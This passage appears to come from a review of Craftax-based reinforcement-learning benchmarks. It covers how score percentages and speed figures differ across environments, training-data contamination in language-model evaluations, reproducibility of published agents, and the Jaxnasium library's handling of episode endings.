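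### Percentages and speeds that don't compare

Craftax, its multi-agent versions and Alem all report scores as a percentage of the maximum reward, but the maximum differs between environments. A score of 15% is 34 points in Craftax and 34 per agent in Craftax-MA. In Craftax-Coop it is 87 of 581 points for the whole team, or 29 per agent.

A score of 15% in Alem means 56 of 376 points. If one of three agents collects wood, the team gets full credit for that achievement in Alem but a third of the credit in Craftax-Coop. Alem's total is also a weighted average of two percentages, so Gemini's 13.8% on base tasks and 17.5% on coordination combine to 15.4%. Readers don't need to make these conversions when researchers publish raw points for each achievement.

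Speed claims are also hard to reproduce, because they depend on the hardware and the workload. The JAX version of Craftax trained 2.5 times as fast on Matthews and colleagues' RTX 4090 as on the older card in brycelelbach's table. Infatoshi's C port of the full game ran at 10 million steps per second with random actions and at 544,000 during training. On the C version of Craftax-Classic, storing worlds in advance raised the speed of the simulator alone, on one processor thread, from 2.6 to 5.5 million steps per second. Training speed stayed at 2.9 million, because the simulator took only 10–13% of the training time.

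### Language models that change or already know the game

A trained agent stays the same once its weights are saved. A commercial language model is available only while its company offers it, and outsiders cannot check whether it has changed. Of the 13 models that Tessera and colleagues tested on Alem, the two strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, ran on their makers' servers. Anyone can download the other 11 and repeat those tests. The team also published the models' game records, so others can still check its analysis of Gemini's messages if Gemini becomes unavailable.

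Even on new maps, a language model can use what it read about the game during training, because the recipes and floors are the same on every map. The Craftax code has included a written tutorial on the rules, intended for use with language models, and a model trained on public code could have seen it.

Alem's joint tasks offer some protection. Even with the full rules of Craftax, Gemma 4 31B scored close to zero on coordination until it also received the rules for joint tasks. This is much weaker evidence about base tasks, where recipes learned in pretraining are useful, and it comes from one model.

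The protection will also wear off, because Alem's rules, code and game records have been public since 2026 and later models may know the joint tasks before they start. A rise in scores between two generations of models could come partly from this prior knowledge. Changing the rules is a better safeguard than changing the maps. When Zabounidis and colleagues changed the materials needed to build a crafting table in Craftax-Classic, their method failed almost completely until it could correct its manual from experience. A benchmark that changed a few recipes for each test would show whether a player had learned the game by playing it or remembered it from training.

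### What other researchers can reuse

Most of the problems above were found because researchers published their code. Others could compare Craftax with its ports, find the sapling bug, and notice that a paper gave the wrong number of actions.

Trained agents are worth publishing as well. Alem has 120 downloadable agents, 60 of which trained for a billion steps. Retraining those 60 could take nearly 120 days on one GPU, at up to two days each. Another group can test the saved agents on new worlds, pair agents from different runs, or calculate a different average without any training. But to find out whether the same algorithm would do equally well in a new run, they would have to train it again.

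Separately written copies of PPO may differ in small ways that affect the score, and a common interface like Jaxnasium's removes this other source of error. The library, by Ponse and colleagues, reads an environment's nested description of its observations and actions, then builds a network with one input part for each kind of observation and one output for each kind of action. In a game with several agents, the description has one entry per agent, and by default each agent learns independently, as in IPPO. The library also includes tools for running many seeds and searching over settings.

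Jaxnasium also handles the ends of episodes more carefully than Craftax does. Craftax's `step` function returns the same `done` signal whether the player has died or run out of time. Most learning algorithms need to distinguish the two, because a dead player can earn nothing more, while a player who ran out of time could have gone on collecting rewards. Jaxnasium uses separate signals and keeps the last observation, so the algorithm can estimate the rewards from the rest of the episode. The distinction makes no difference for agents that die after a few hundred steps, but it begins to matter when agents survive for tens of thousands.

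Using one implementation for every game makes scores easier to compare between games, but it doesn't reproduce older scores. Jaxnasium's PPO uses a newer kind of network by default, while Matthews and colleagues used four plain layers of 512 units for the 2024 baseline. To reproduce PPO's 11.9% on Craftax, a researcher would have to restore the old network and settings, which the library allows, and install the old version of the game.
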